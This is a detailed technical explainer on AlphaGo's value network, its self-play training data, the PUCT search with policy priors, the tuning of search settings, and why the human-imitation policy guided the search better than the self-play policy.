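The value network has nearly the same layers as the policy networks, but it outputs a single number between −1 and 1 instead of 361 probabilities. It also takes an extra input plane showing whether Black or White is to move. The other planes mark stones only as the player's own or the opponent's, so they don't show which side gets the 7.5 points of komi. DeepMind trained the network only for that komi, so komi stayed at 7.5 even in the test games where opponents started with four free moves.

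At each training step the computer took 32 positions s_k with their results z_k and changed the weights θ by

Δθ = (α / 32) Σ_k (z_k − v_θ(s_k)) ∂v_θ(s_k)/∂θ

Training reduces the squared difference between prediction and result. If the network outputs 0.4 and the player to move wins, the difference is +0.6 and the update raises the output. If that player loses, the difference is −1.4 and the update lowers it. If the player wins 70% of the games from that position, the average difference is 0.7 × 0.6 − 0.3 × 1.4 = 0, so the output settles at 0.4, the correct value.

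Even at the correct value, the average squared error in this position is 0.7 × 0.6² + 0.3 × 1.4² = 0.84, because no single number can match both wins and losses. The error can approach zero only in positions where the game is nearly decided.

Silver and colleagues don't state the scale of the errors they report, but they probably report half the squared difference. With the plain squared difference, a network that always outputs 0 would score 1. But their graph of errors on human games stops at 0.50, even for positions about 15 moves into the game, when each side is about equally likely to win. Halving the squared difference would give the network that always outputs 0 a score of 0.5.

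### Why human games were not enough

DeepMind first trained the value network on every position in the KGS games. The error was 0.19 on the training positions but 0.37 on test positions, because the network had largely memorized the results of particular games.

The same games had worked for imitation. The match version of the imitation policy predicted 58.0% of moves in its training positions and 55.4% in test positions, a small gap. Each position had its own label, the move the human played. The value network's label is the winner, which is the same for every position in a game, even though each position differs from the next by only about one stone. The 29.4 million positions, around 180 per game, therefore carry only 160,000 separate results. By a count of its filters, the value network has about four million weights, enough to recognize a game from a distinctive arrangement of stones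 and recall who won.

Taking one position from each human game would have removed the repetition, but it would have left only 160,000 examples, too few for a network of this size. *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* (2017) attributes the overfitting to the limited supply of human game records. DeepMind needed millions of different games, and only a program could play that many.

### Thirty million games, one position from each

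To make each training example, the computer picked a number U at random between 1 and 450. The imitation policy played the first U − 1 moves for both sides, drawing each move from its probabilities. For move U, the computer picked a legal move at random. The self-play policy then played both sides to the end of the game. DeepMind kept only the position right after the random move, together with the final result. It collected over 30 million positions this way, each from a different game.

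The label has to be the result of the self-play policy playing both sides from the recorded position, which is true only for positions after the random move. If DeepMind had recorded the position just before that move, a terrible random move could have caused a winning position to be labeled a loss. The imitation policy and the random move affect which positions enter the data, but they don't bias the values, because v_ρ(s) depends only on how the game continues from s, and the self-play policy makes every move from there.

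These early moves add variety. The self-play policy had probably become more predictable than the imitation policy, so its games from the empty board would have repeated similar openings. The random move adds positions that neither policy would be likely to reach, often ones where a player has just made a bad mistake. These positions are useful because a search also has to evaluate what follows bad moves. Varying U gives the network positions from every stage of the game. Many games must have ended before move 450, and Silver and colleagues don't say what happened when U was larger than the number of moves in the game. Presumably DeepMind discarded those games.

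Other accounts often simplify this procedure. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) says the self-play policy played every game from the first move. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) says the positions came from "a small self-play search", though the published method involves no search. The confusion is understandable, because the main text of the *Nature* paper also says that the self-play policy played against itself, and only the methods section describes the role of the imitation policy.

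Training the value network took a week on 50 GPUs. It ran for 50 million steps of 32 positions each, or about 53 passes through the data. The error was 0.226 on training positions and 0.234 on test positions, a gap of 0.008, while the network trained on human games had a gap of 0.18. The two networks' test errors, 0.234 and 0.37, are less comparable than the gaps, because the first was measured on self-play positions and the second on human games, and some sets of games are easier to predict than others.

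The remedy took a lot of computation. At about 200 moves a game, 30 million games require around 6 billion network evaluations, and DeepMind kept only one position from each game. The day after the paper appeared, Petr Baudis, who co-wrote the Go program Pachi, wrote on the computer-go mailing list that even a tenth of this would be difficult for individual programmers. He suggested using a smaller network and taking a few positions from each game.

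DeepMind later found a way to avoid memorization that took less computation. For comparison with AlphaGo Zero, its 2017 program that learned without human games, Silver and colleagues trained a single network on the KGS games to predict both the human's move and the winner. They gave errors in predicting the winner a hundredth of the weight of errors in predicting the move, so the network had to learn features that were useful for choosing moves. Its error in predicting the winner was 0.177 on training data and 0.185 on test data. The 2017 paper lists these figures next to the earlier 0.19 and 0.37, but its graph divides squared errors by four, so the two sets may not be on the same scale.

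### Why this was not Q-learning

Q-learning learns Q(s, a), the worth of making move a in position s. After each move it adjusts this number towards the reward plus the worth of the best next move. In Go the reward is zero until the game ends and the opponent moves next, so the target is

−max_b Q(s_a, b)

where b ranges over the opponent's replies. This target is itself an estimate. The program learns from its own opinion of the next position, and actual results enter only at the last move and work their way backwards over many updates.

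Suppose White's last move led to the earlier position, where Black can play at A or in the empty corner at B. Q-learning would calculate the target as if Black takes the corner, which is worth +0.4, so the target for White's last move would be −0.4. AlphaGo's method would play the game out using the policy. Because the policy often chooses moves other than the corner, the results would average +0.2 for Black, and the value network would learn to predict that average.

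Q-learning estimates the result if both sides choose the best move at every turn, and it changes the policy as it learns, since its policy is to make the move with the highest Q. AlphaGo's value network estimates how well a fixed policy does, including its mistakes. Reinforcement learning researchers call this Monte Carlo policy evaluation, which means estimating a policy's value by averaging the results of games it has played. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses this term for the value network. *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (2017), an economic analysis of game programs, describes the same step as a "plain-vanilla regression" once the simulated games exist.

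Learning from final results avoids inheriting errors from the network's other estimates, but a single result is weak evidence about a position, so the method needs many games. Learning from the next position's estimate uses each game more fully but can spread mistakes from one position to another. Both approaches predate AlphaGo. According to Silver and colleagues, programs for Othello and Scrabble fitted value functions to the results of self-play games, while the Go programs NeuroGo and RLGO used temporal-difference learning, a relative of Q-learning that learns from estimates of later positions, and reached only a weak amateur level.

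Part of the confusion probably comes from the letter Q, which also appears in AlphaGo's search. For every move a in every position s of its tree, the search stores

Q(s, a) = (1 − λ) × W_v / N_v + λ × W_r / N_r

Here W_v is the sum of the value network's estimates from simulations that passed through the move, and N_v is the number of those estimates. W_r and N_r are the same for rollout results, and λ is 0.5. If the first three simulations through a move give combined estimates of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, then Q is 0.4. If the next gives −0.2, Q drops to 0.25. Q-learning would use the value of the best reply, while the search averages over all the replies it has tried. The search gradually spends more simulations on the strongest replies, so the average moves towards the value of the best one. The search doesn't change any network weights, and its Q values apply only to the game in progress.

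In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Eric Jang*, Jang, a former robotics researcher at Google DeepMind who rebuilt AlphaGo, explains that tree search plans through positions the program has not reached, while Q-learning plans over games it has already played. It is also easy to mistake AlphaGo's method for Q-learning because the *Nature* paper's section on the value network has "reinforcement learning" in its title, and because DeepMind was already well known for a program that learned to play Atari video games by Q-learning.

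### How accurate it was

Silver and colleagues tested the value network on positions from human expert games, comparing its predictions with the games' results. They also estimated each position's value by averaging the outcomes of 100 rollouts from it, separately for random moves, the fast rollout policy, the imitation policy and the self-play policy. They plotted the errors against the number of moves already played.

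The value network was more accurate than the fast rollout policy at every stage of the game. A single evaluation came close to the accuracy of 100 rollouts by the self-play policy while using 15,000 times less computation, which matches 100 games of about 150 moves each with one network evaluation per move. At 3 milliseconds per evaluation, the 100 rollouts would take 45 seconds for one position, about nine times as long as AlphaGo had for a whole turn.

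The value network could hardly be expected to do much better than match those rollouts closely, since the same policy produced its training results. Averaging 100 rollouts leaves a random error of at most about 0.1, which adds no more than 0.01 to the plain squared error. The human results are a harder test for both methods, because both estimate how games between two copies of the self-play policy end, and people play differently.

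AlphaGo played better with rollouts alone than with the value network alone, even though the value network judged single positions more accurately. In DeepMind's tests, the rollout-only version was rated 2,416 and the version with only the value network 2,177, and the rollout version won 61% of the games between them. Speed is a likely reason. Each processor thread ran about 1,000 rollouts a second from an empty board, so 40 threads could finish up to 200,000 in five seconds. Each of the six GPUs assigned to the value network took about 5 milliseconds per evaluation, so together they could make only about 6,000 in that time.

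The two kinds of evaluation also make different mistakes. Rollouts score finished games exactly, but the players in those games are weak. The value network estimates the outcomes of games between much stronger players, and its estimates can be wrong. The full program, which used both, won at least 95% of its games against versions that used only one.

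## How did the search use the policy's move probabilities?

AlphaGo ran the imitation policy once on each position it added to its search tree and stored the resulting move probabilities there as priors. Every later simulation that reached the position used these priors to help choose a move. The priors therefore influenced which positions the value network and the rollouts evaluated.

### One simulation, step by step

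A simulation starts from the position on the board and goes down the tree one move at a time. For each legal move a in a position s, the tree stores the prior P(s, a), the number N(s, a) of simulations that have followed the move, and their average value Q(s, a) for the player making it. At each position the simulation follows the move with the highest score:

score(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

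This rule is called PUCT, short for "Predictive Upper Confidence bounds applied to Trees" according to the *Alphazero Primer*, a guide by the developers of the chess program Leela Chess Zero. Σ_b N(s, b) is the number of simulations that have passed through the position and chosen a move there. The exploration constant c was 5 in the match against Fan Hui. Everything after Q is a bonus proportional to the prior that shrinks as the move collects simulations. Early on, the priors mostly determine where simulations go, and later the average results do.

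Eventually the simulation makes a move that leads out of the tree. AlphaGo added the new position to the tree only after about 40 simulations had reached it, because the policy network was slow. Two of the eight GPUs ran that network, each taking 4.8 milliseconds per position, so together they could process only about 2,000 positions in five seconds. AlphaGo adjusted the threshold during play to match the GPUs' speed. A new position used rough priors from the tree policy, a linear model like the rollout policy but with more features, until the imitation policy's probabilities were ready. AlphaGo also rescaled those probabilities with a temperature of 0.67, and a later section discusses whether this flattened or sharpened them.

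Next, AlphaGo evaluates the position at the end of the line with the value network and a rollout, and weights them equally. If the network estimates 0.3 for Black and Black wins the rollout, the combined value is 0.65. If Black loses, it is −0.35. The network evaluates each position only once, but every simulation that reaches it plays a new rollout, so a position may have one network estimate and 40 rollout results. AlphaGo averages the two kinds of result separately, so the network's estimate still counts for half.

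Finally, the computer adds one visit to each move on the line. With a value of 0.65 for Black, it includes 0.65 in the averages of Black's moves and −0.65 in the averages of White's.

When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the most visited move. This is safer than playing the move with the highest average, since a move might average 0.6 over three lucky simulations while a well-tested one averages 0.4 over 5,000. If the most visited move doesn't have the highest average, AlphaGo searches for longer. After playing, it keeps the part of the tree below its move and continues from there on the next turn.

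### How long a low prior delays a move

Suppose the search is choosing between moves A and B, and ignore the other legal moves. Every simulation so far has followed A, which has an average value of 0.10. Nobody has tried B, so it has no average, and the search counts it as 0. After n simulations the scores are

A: 0.10 + 5 × P_A × √n / (1 + n)

B: 0 + 5 × P_B × √n

If moves A and B have prior probabilities of 0.50 and 0.10, A has the higher score after four simulations, 1.10 to 1.00. After five, B has the higher score, 1.12 to 1.03, so the next simulation follows B.

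If the policy is much more confident and gives A a probability of 0.95 and B 0.002, then after five simulations A's score is 1.87 and B's is 0.02. A's bonus shrinks as the search simulates A more. B's bonus grows, but so slowly that the scores only cross after about 750 simulations, when both are about 0.27.

Most of the delay comes from the ratio of the priors. If A's average were also 0, B would get its first simulation once 1 + n exceeded P_A / P_B, which takes 5 simulations with the moderate priors and 475 with the confident ones. A's lead of 0.10 makes no difference in the first case but adds about 270 simulations in the second.

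The figures also depend on counting an untried move as 0, which the *Nature* paper does not spell out. Cazenave (2021), in *Batch Monte Carlo Tree Search*, says that AlphaGo did this, and Lc0's guide says the same of AlphaZero, DeepMind's later program for Go, chess and shogi. Gian-Carlo Pascutto, who wrote the Go program Leela, recalled asking AlphaGo's developer Aja Huang about it, and Huang "politely ignored the question". Other choices give very different delays:

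| Value given to an untried move | Simulations before B, priors 0.50 and 0.10 | Simulations before B, priors 0.95 and 0.002 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | about 750 |
| A's average, 0.10 | 5 | about 475 |
| −1, a certain loss | 13 | about 13,000 |

Cazenave argues that a fixed value in the middle of the scale can make the search either too narrow or too wide. With the confident priors, the search would first try B after about 1,700 simulations if A's average were 0.30, but after only about 300 if it were −0.10. So the search tries fewer alternatives when its evaluations are good and more when they are bad. In his tests with his own Go network, a search that gave untried moves the average value of the tried ones beat a search that used the fixed value in 87% of games at 32 evaluations a move and in 98% at 256. AlphaGo's searches were much larger, so the fixed value may have hurt it less.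 *Learning to play the Chess Variant Crazyhouse above World Champion Level* (2019) reports the opposite change, counting untried moves as losses because counting them as draws spread the search too thinly.

The example also assumes that simulations run one at a time, but AlphaGo ran 40 at once. To keep them from all following the same line, it counted each unfinished simulation as three lost games until the result came in. Suppose 300 simulations have gone through A and the other 39 threads are all exploring A. Their 117 temporary losses would lower A's score enough for the next thread to try B, long before the 750th simulation. This mainly matters at the current board position, which every thread passes through. Threads rarely meet deeper in the tree, so the one-at-a-time calculation is more accurate there.

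### Why the prior matters most deep in the tree

The prior still matters after B gets its first simulation. Suppose B is the better move, with an average of 0.30 against A's 0.10, and that these averages stay constant. PUCT divides the simulations so that the two scores stay roughly equal. Setting the visit counts equal in the formula shows that B becomes the most visited move after about

n = (2c × (P_A − P_B) / (Q_B − Q_A))²

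simulations in that position. With priors of 0.95 for A and 0.05 for B, that is (10 × 0.9 / 0.2)² = 45², or about 2,000. With priors of 0.70 and 0.30 it is only 400. Since the difference in value is squared, a move that is better by half as much needs four times as many simulations.

With the 0.95 and 0.05 priors, B gets about 8% of the first 100 simulations, 33% of the first 1,000 and 77% of the first 10,000. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) proves more generally that the shares of visits approximate a compromise between choosing the moves with the highest values and staying close to the prior. After n simulations, the weight on the prior is roughly proportional to 1/√n, so it halves each time the number of simulations quadruples.

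Only positions near the top of the tree get thousands of simulations. Suppose a search runs 100,000 simulations, and half of those that reach each position follow the most popular move there. The position ten moves down the main line then gets only about 100 simulations, and positions off the main line at that depth get fewer. With about 100 simulations, a move with a prior of 0.002 probably won't be tried even once, and a clearly better move with a prior of 0.05 will get about eight.

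This affects the choice at the top of the tree, because the value of Black's current move depends on White's best replies later. If White has a winning reply ten moves ahead and the policy gives it a probability of 0.002, the search will overrate the line leading to it. Keeping the tree from one turn to the next helps, since that position will get more simulations as it comes closer, but by then Black may already have committed to the line.

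Pascutto described this problem in May 2017 on the computer-go mailing list, in a discussion that Yamashita (2017) started under the title *mini-max with Policy and Value network*. He wrote that, in practice, Leela did not search moves with a prior below 0.1%, and that he regularly saw positions where one of them was the winning move. In the position he posted, Leela's policy gave 94.46%, 4.20% and 1.31% to three moves and 0.03% to all the others combined. White had an immediate win starting with the fourth-ranked move but played the top-ranked move instead. Black could then have won by half a point by playing where White should have, but the policy gave 99.9% to a different move, and Leela resigned for Black.

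With AlphaGo's exploration constant and a favorite move valued at 0.10, a move with a prior of 0.03% would first be tried after almost 10,000 simulations. Pascutto had tried to fix this by setting a minimum probability for every move, but hadn't found a way to do it without weakening the program. Simulations spent on hundreds of unlikely moves leave fewer for reading the likely ones more deeply.

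AlphaGo's selection rule is a variant of one that Rosin (2009) proposed in *Multi-armed Bandits with Episode Context*. Go programmers were already combining move predictions with search, for example by starting with the top-ranked moves and bringing in the others much later, but with little theory behind these methods. Rosin studied a gambler who plays n times on a row of slot machines with unknown payouts and has a prediction, which may be wrong, of which machine is best. With Rosin's algorithm, the gambler's expected loss compared with always playing the best machine is at most

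17 × √(n log n) / M

where M is the weight the prediction gave to the best machine. Lowering M from 0.10 to 0.002 raises this limit fifty times. How the prediction divides the remaining weight among the other machines doesn't affect the limit at all.

Rosin's guarantee does not apply directly to AlphaGo, because AlphaGo uses a different formula and a move's estimated value changes as the search explores the replies. The guarantee does suggest judging a prior by how much probability it gives the best move in positions where its most probable move is wrong. A policy's win rate without search measures this only indirectly.

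### What a good prior was worth

DeepMind tested versions of AlphaGo with parts removed or replaced, all on a single machine with five seconds a move.

| Version | Source of priors | Positions judged by | Elo rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full program | Imitation policy | Value network and rollouts | 2,890 |
| Without value network | Imitation policy | Rollouts | 2,416 |
| Without rollouts | Imitation policy | Value network | 2,177 |
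| Simple priors | Tree policy | Value network and rollouts | 2,077 |
| Simple priors, without rollouts | Tree policy | Value network | 1,655 |
| Imitation policy alone | No search | No search | 1,517 |
| Simple priors, without value network | Tree policy | Rollouts | 1,457 |

Replacing the imitation policy with the tree policy lowered AlphaGo's rating by 813 Elo points, more than removing the rollouts (713) or the value network (474). The rating dropped this much even though the tree-policy version had all eight GPUs available for its value network, while the full program had six. The imitation policy also helped the weaker versions, adding 522 points when only the value network evaluated positions and 959 when only rollouts did.

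Matching the gain from better priors with more search would have taken much more computation. In a separate test at two seconds a move, going from one search thread to 40 raised the rating by 687 points, from 2,203 to 2,890, which is less than that gain. Silver and colleagues note that AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue did against Kasparov, and credit the policy network with choosing them well. Earlier Go programs had relied on shortcuts such as crediting a move with the results of simulations that played it later in the game. AlphaGo's developers found that these shortcuts no longer seemed to help once the search used the network's priors.

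The version with simple priors used a value network, rollouts and five seconds of search, while the imitation policy alone picked its moves without looking ahead. Based on their ratings, the version with simple priors should have won about 96% of the direct games between them. It won 52%, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 67%. But the two performed very differently against other opponents. The version with simple priors won 80% of its games against Crazy Stone, and the imitation policy alone won 8%, which explains most of the difference in rating.

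These results compare a deep network with a much cruder pattern-matcher, so they show that the quality of the priors can matter a great deal, but not which of two strong networks would supply better priors.

### Tuning the search settings

The best settings for a search depend on its networks. In *Spatial Average Pooling for Computer Go*, Cazenave found that 0.3 was the best exploration constant for his program Golois, which used the same variant of PUCT as AlphaGo. He suggested that his policy was good enough for the search to need less exploration. His position values ran from 0 to 1, so 0.3 corresponds to 0.6 on AlphaGo's scale, far below AlphaGo's 5. He also ran only 40 to 80 simulations a move. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) uses 1.5 for a chess program. If AlphaGo had used 1.5, the move with a prior of 0.002 in the example would have waited about 1,900 simulations instead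 of 750.

*Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes how DeepMind chose its settings. The team began by varying one setting at a time and playing 1,000 games for each value. Each value took about 6.7 hours on 400 GPUs, so testing five values for each of six settings would have taken more than eight days.

The team switched to Bayesian optimization, which uses earlier results to choose the next test. AlphaGo plays 50 games with one combination of settings against a fixed version of itself. The optimizer then fits a statistical model that predicts the win rate of every other combination and the uncertainty of each prediction. It tests the combination with the largest expected improvement next, and repeats the process for up to a few hundred rounds.

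In two rounds of AlphaGo's design before the Lee Sedol match, tuning the search settings raised the win rate against the untuned version from 50% to 63.2% in one round and 64.4% in the other, gains of 94 and 103 Elo points. These settings included the exploration constant, the tempering of the networks' output and the mix of value network and rollouts. Tuning added more to the fast versions that generated training games at about 0.25 seconds a move, with gains of 300, 285, 145 and 129 Elo points for four successive versions.

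The best values were often far from the ones the team had chosen by hand. They also depended on one another, so tuning one setting at a time, or sometimes even two, could not find them. This makes policies harder to compare, because an exploration constant and temperature tuned for one policy may put another at a disadvantage. A fair test would tune the settings separately for each policy.

Tuning also led Chen and colleagues to replace the fixed equal weights on the value network and rollouts with weights that varied with the move number. The best formula relied more on the value network early in the game and more on rollouts towards the end. They explained that the network was better at judging the whole board in the opening, while rollouts became accurate once few moves remained. The formulas that worked well all gave the two close to equal weight around move 150, shortly before the stage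 when AlphaGo's self-play games were usually decided.

With each new version, the optimization gave more weight to the value network, and DeepMind eventually dropped rollouts. Removing them had lowered the 2015 program's rating by 713 points, so the value network must have improved considerably in between. Programmers outside DeepMind still needed rollouts. In Yamashita's thread in May 2017, Pascutto reported that they still helped Leela a lot, and noted that DeepMind had trained its value network on more data than anyone else could get.

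## What did DeepMind find when it compared the two policies?

DeepMind found that, without search, the self-play policy played Go better than the imitation policy. Its games were also better for training the value network. But AlphaGo was stronger when the imitation policy, rather than the self-play policy, supplied the priors for its search.

| Job | Better policy | What DeepMind published |
| --- | --- | --- |
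| Playing without search | Self-play | It won more than 80% of games |
| Supplying priors for the search | Imitation | One sentence, no figures |
| Playing the value network's training games | Self-play | One sentence, no figures |

Silver and colleagues found that the imitation policy "performed better in AlphaGo" than the stronger self-play policy, "presumably because humans select a diverse beam of promising moves", while reinforcement learning looks for the single best move. A beam is the small set of moves that a search concentrates on. DeepMind observed the difference in performance, but the explanation is a guess. The researchers also found that a value function based on the self-play policy did better in AlphaGo than one based on the imitation policy.

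These results are consistent because playing a game and guiding a search use a policy differently. A policy that plays by itself has to find good moves without help, while one that supplies priors only suggests moves, and the search can correct it. In the position with points A and B, the policy gave the better move, B, a probability of 30%. Learning to play B every time would raise its expected result from 0.2 to 0.4 in raw play, but would hardly help a search that already finds B from a prior of 30%.

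That explains how a stronger policy could fail to improve the search, but not why the self-play policy made it worse. This is surprising because, in DeepMind's tests of equally fast imitation networks, the ones that were stronger without search were also stronger with it. One network was 85 Elo points weaker than the match version without search and 70 points weaker with it. Another was 147 points weaker without search and 115 with it. The self-play policy was at least 240 points stronger without search, so the same pattern would have given AlphaGo a gain of almost 200 points. The gain might well have been smaller, since the 256-filter network was 123 points stronger without search but only 35 points stronger with it, partly because it was slower. Even a 35-point gain would have been a reason to use the self-play policy.

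### How strong the evidence is

Silver and colleagues don't report a win rate or the number of games for their comparison of the two policies as search priors. Their tournament included seven versions of AlphaGo, and every version with a policy network used the imitation policy. Their table of networks with and without search also covers only imitation networks. "Performed better" could therefore mean that the imitation policy won 52% of the games (a gap of 14 Elo points) or 90% (about 380 points).

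The number of games matters most if the gap was small. Distinguishing a 55% win rate from an even one takes about 400 games at 95% confidence, and a 52% win rate takes about 2,400. Some of the published comparisons used far fewer. AlphaGo without rollouts won 65% of its games against the version with simple priors, but the confidence interval runs from 52% to 75%, which implies fewer than 100 games. But when Chen and colleagues first tried tuning the search, they played 1,000 games for each value of a setting, which gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. DeepMind could easily have measured the effect of swapping the policies that precisely, but nobody outside the company knows whether it did.

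The search settings are a more serious problem. Silver and colleagues list only the settings AlphaGo used against Fan Hui, and don't say whether they looked for better ones for the self-play policy. If they tuned the search around the imitation policy and then swapped in the self-play policy, the test favored the imitation policy. The exploration constant and the temperature probably matter most, since both change how much the search concentrates on the moves the policy rates highest.

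Two later rounds of tuning each improved AlphaGo by about 100 Elo points. The best settings changed when DeepMind moved the program to TPUs, Google's own chips for running neural networks, because the networks then ran faster. If the self-play policy was less than 100 points behind, separate tuning might have closed the gap or reversed it. But tuning would have had to help the self-play policy much more than it helped the imitation policy to produce the 200-point gain that might be expected from its raw strength.

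Several other details of the test are missing:

- **The value network.** Two sources of priors and two value networks make four possible programs, and DeepMind published results for only one of them, with imitation priors and a value network trained on self-play games. Silver and colleagues don't say which value network they used when they compared the priors, or which priors they used when they compared the value networks.
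- **The version of the self-play policy.** The policy in the test could have come from either the first run of self-play training or the slightly better second one.
- **The length of the search.** Priors have less influence after more simulations, so the gap at five seconds a move on one machine could differ from the gap in a match on 176 GPUs.

DeepMind probably did see a real difference between the policies with the search settings it was using. It was presenting AlphaGo as a success for reinforcement learning, so it would have been simpler to report that the self-play policy also guided the search. Instead, it reported that the imitation policy guided the search better, and it used that policy in a match against a professional. There is much weaker evidence that the imitation policy would still have done better if DeepMind had tuned the search for each policy.

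### What the team has said since

DeepMind does not seem to have published a figure for the comparison since then. Programmers asked about the paper as soon as it appeared, but Aja Huang told the computer-go mailing list in February 2016 that he was not allowed to answer some of their questions before the Lee Sedol match. Chen and colleagues' 2018 paper describes in detail how the search was tuned but does not mention a test of the self-play policy.

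By then DeepMind had less reason to return to the question. Chen and colleagues explain that the team trained both the policy and value networks on data from fast games that AlphaGo played using search. This gave DeepMind an alternative to the 2016 paper's two policy networks, one that copied humans and one that learned from self-play without search.

Chris Maddison designed and trained the early networks as an intern at DeepMind. In *AlphaGo and game-playing* (Maddison, 2021), a lecture for statistics students at the University of Toronto, he charts the internship's progress from a three-layer imitation network to a 12-layer network trained by reinforcement learning. He says these results led DeepMind to form a large team to combine neural networks with tree search. So DeepMind seems to have developed self-play training to make a better player without search, before it had a search for the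 network to guide. Maddison describes the policy network's job in the finished program as biasing the search's exploration, and does not discuss the choice between the two policies.

### Common misreadings

The self-play policy was the stronger player without search and did worse only at guiding this particular search. Silver and colleagues call it "stronger" in the same sentence that reports its worse performance as a prior.

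AlphaGo used the human-imitation policy, not the self-play policy, to choose which moves to search. People often get this wrong, and DeepMind's own summaries encourage the mistake. In their 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero, Silver and colleagues describe the program that beat Fan Hui as having a single policy network, which learned from human moves and which DeepMind "subsequently refined by policy-gradient reinforcement learning". They then say that the policy network narrowed the search, so anyone who knows only this summary will think AlphaGo used the refined network for that.

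Maddison's lecture also treats the two policies as one, but with the opposite effect. He introduces a "Policy Net" trained on human games, then says that DeepMind trained the value network on games the Policy Net played against itself. Taken literally, this means the imitation policy produced the value network's data. That policy played the opening moves, but the self-play policy played the moves that determined the results.

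The self-play policy started as a copy of the finished imitation policy, so the imitation policy could not have learned to copy it. Some readers have thought that it did. They may have been thinking of AlphaGo Zero, whose network does learn to predict moves that the program itself chose.

Even experts found the roles of the networks confusing. The day after the paper came out, Petr Baudis correctly explained on the mailing list that the self-play policy served only to train the value network. But he wondered whether programmers could skip the self-play policy, because he thought a version of AlphaGo had beaten Zen and Crazy Stone without it. That version had only replaced the policy network in the search with simple priors. It still used the full program's value network, which had learned from the self-play policy's games.

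DeepMind's comparison covered one self-play network after one day of policy gradient training, so it doesn't show that human games always produce better priors than self-play. AlphaGo Zero learned entirely from self-play by a different method, and within 24 hours of training it was beating a program that had the same network design and search but had learned from human games.

### What an adequate experiment would measure

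A convincing test would need at least four measurements:

1. The win rate between two copies of AlphaGo that differ only in the policy supplying the priors. Both should use the same value network and the same number of simulations per move, and they should play at least 1,000 games. Repeating the match with short and long searches would show whether the gap shrinks as the priors lose influence.
2. The same win rate after tuning the exploration constant, temperature and other settings separately for each policy. If the self-play policy caught up, the original result was mostly about the settings.
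3. The entropy of both policies on the same positions, before and after applying the temperature. DeepMind's explanation assumes that the imitation policy spreads its probability more widely, and this would show by how much.
4. The strength of the self-play policy's earlier versions, both in raw play and as priors. DeepMind saved a copy every 500 training steps for the pool of opponents, which makes 20 copies by the end. They would show whether self-play training made the priors worse from the start, or improved them for a while and then went too far.

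The tuning would take the most computation, but DeepMind had enough computing power to do it. At Chen and colleagues' rate of 1,000 games in 6.7 hours on 400 GPUs, testing 200 combinations of settings with 50 games each would take just under three days for each policy. A final match of 1,000 games would add 6.7 hours, so the first two measurements, at a single search length, would take about six days. Measuring entropy would take far less computation, since it only requires running each network once on each position.

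## Was the self-play policy too narrow?

DeepMind's explanation is that playing well and guiding search require different things of a policy. A policy that plays without search needs only one good move in each position, and can ignore others that are nearly as good. A policy that supplies priors has to give reasonable weight to every serious candidate, for both players, because the search may never reach a move with a tiny prior. Self-play training pushes the policy towards a single move, as the three-move example showed, while imitation training keeps the variety in what people play. Self-play could therefore produce a policy that wins more games but guides search worse.

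A made-up example shows that this reversal is possible. Suppose a narrow policy's top choice is the right move in 80% of positions, and in the other 20% it gives its top choice a probability of 0.98 and the right move 0.002. A broad policy's top choice is right in only 60% of positions, but in the other 40% it gives the right move 0.2 and its top choice 0.8. Without search, the narrow policy plays better.

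Assume that the search uses AlphaGo's exploration constant and runs 1,000 simulations per position, and that the average value is 0.30 for the right move and 0.10 for a wrong favorite. When the policy's favorite is wrong, the right move becomes the most visited after about 900 simulations with the broad policy and about 2,400 with the narrow one. The search therefore finds the right move in every position with the broad policy but misses it in 20% of positions with the narrow one. With 5,000 simulations, it finds the right move in every position with either policy.

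A broader policy helps the search only if it puts probability on moves that turn out to be good when its favorite is not, though. The broadest possible policy gives every legal move the same probability, about 0.4% in a typical position, which gives the search no guidance. The tree policy, AlphaGo's simple pattern-based model, was a much cruder predictor than the imitation policy, so it almost certainly spread its probability more widely. Using it for the priors lowered AlphaGo's rating by 813 Elo points.

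### What flattening should do

To flatten a policy, you raise each move's probability to a power below 1 and rescale the results to add up to 1. A power above 1 sharpens the policy. Neither changes how the moves rank by probability.

Suppose imitation training gives three moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and self-play training only raises them to the fourth power and rescales them to sum to 1. They become 0.94, 0.059 and 0.0007, which looks very narrow. But raising these to the power of one quarter and rescaling again brings back 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If DeepMind's explanation is complete, flattening the self-play policy should recover much of the strength lost in search. It might even make the self-play policy better than the imitation policy, since training on wins and losses should also have improved how it ranks moves.

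The outcome is different if self-play also swaps the probabilities of the two lower moves, so that the second has 0.0007 and the third 0.059. Flattening then gives 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The probabilities are spread out again, but the third move wrongly has a larger share than the second. In a real position with 250 legal moves, a good move could rank below dozens of bad ones, and no amount of flattening would change that order.

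So the test shows whether the policy is merely too confident or no longer ranks the good moves near the top. DeepMind does not seem to have published this test.

### Did AlphaGo's temperature of 0.67 flatten or sharpen?

AlphaGo rescaled the imitation policy's probabilities before using them as priors, but it is unclear whether this flattened or sharpened them. Silver and colleagues write the prior as p_σ^β, "with a softmax temperature set to β", and list β as 0.67. An exponent of 0.67 would flatten the probabilities, while a softmax temperature of 0.67 would sharpen them.

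A softmax temperature T normally divides the network's score z for each move, so the move's probability is proportional to e^(z/T), or equivalently to its original probability raised to the power 1/T. A temperature of 0.67 then means a power of about 1.49, which sharpens the distribution. But β appears as a superscript on the probability itself, which, read literally, means raising the probability to the power 0.67 and so flattening the distribution.

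The table shows both readings, for the original three probabilities and for the version that self-play has sharpened.

| Probabilities | First move | Second move | Third move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original policy | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| Original, β as an exponent (flattens) | 0.518 | 0.326 | 0.156 |
| Original, β as a divisor (sharpens) | 0.702 | 0.250 | 0.048 |
| Sharpened policy | 0.940 | 0.059 | 0.0007 |
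| Sharpened, β as an exponent (flattens) | 0.859 | 0.134 | 0.007 |
| Sharpened, β as a divisor (sharpens) | 0.984 | 0.016 | 0.00002 |

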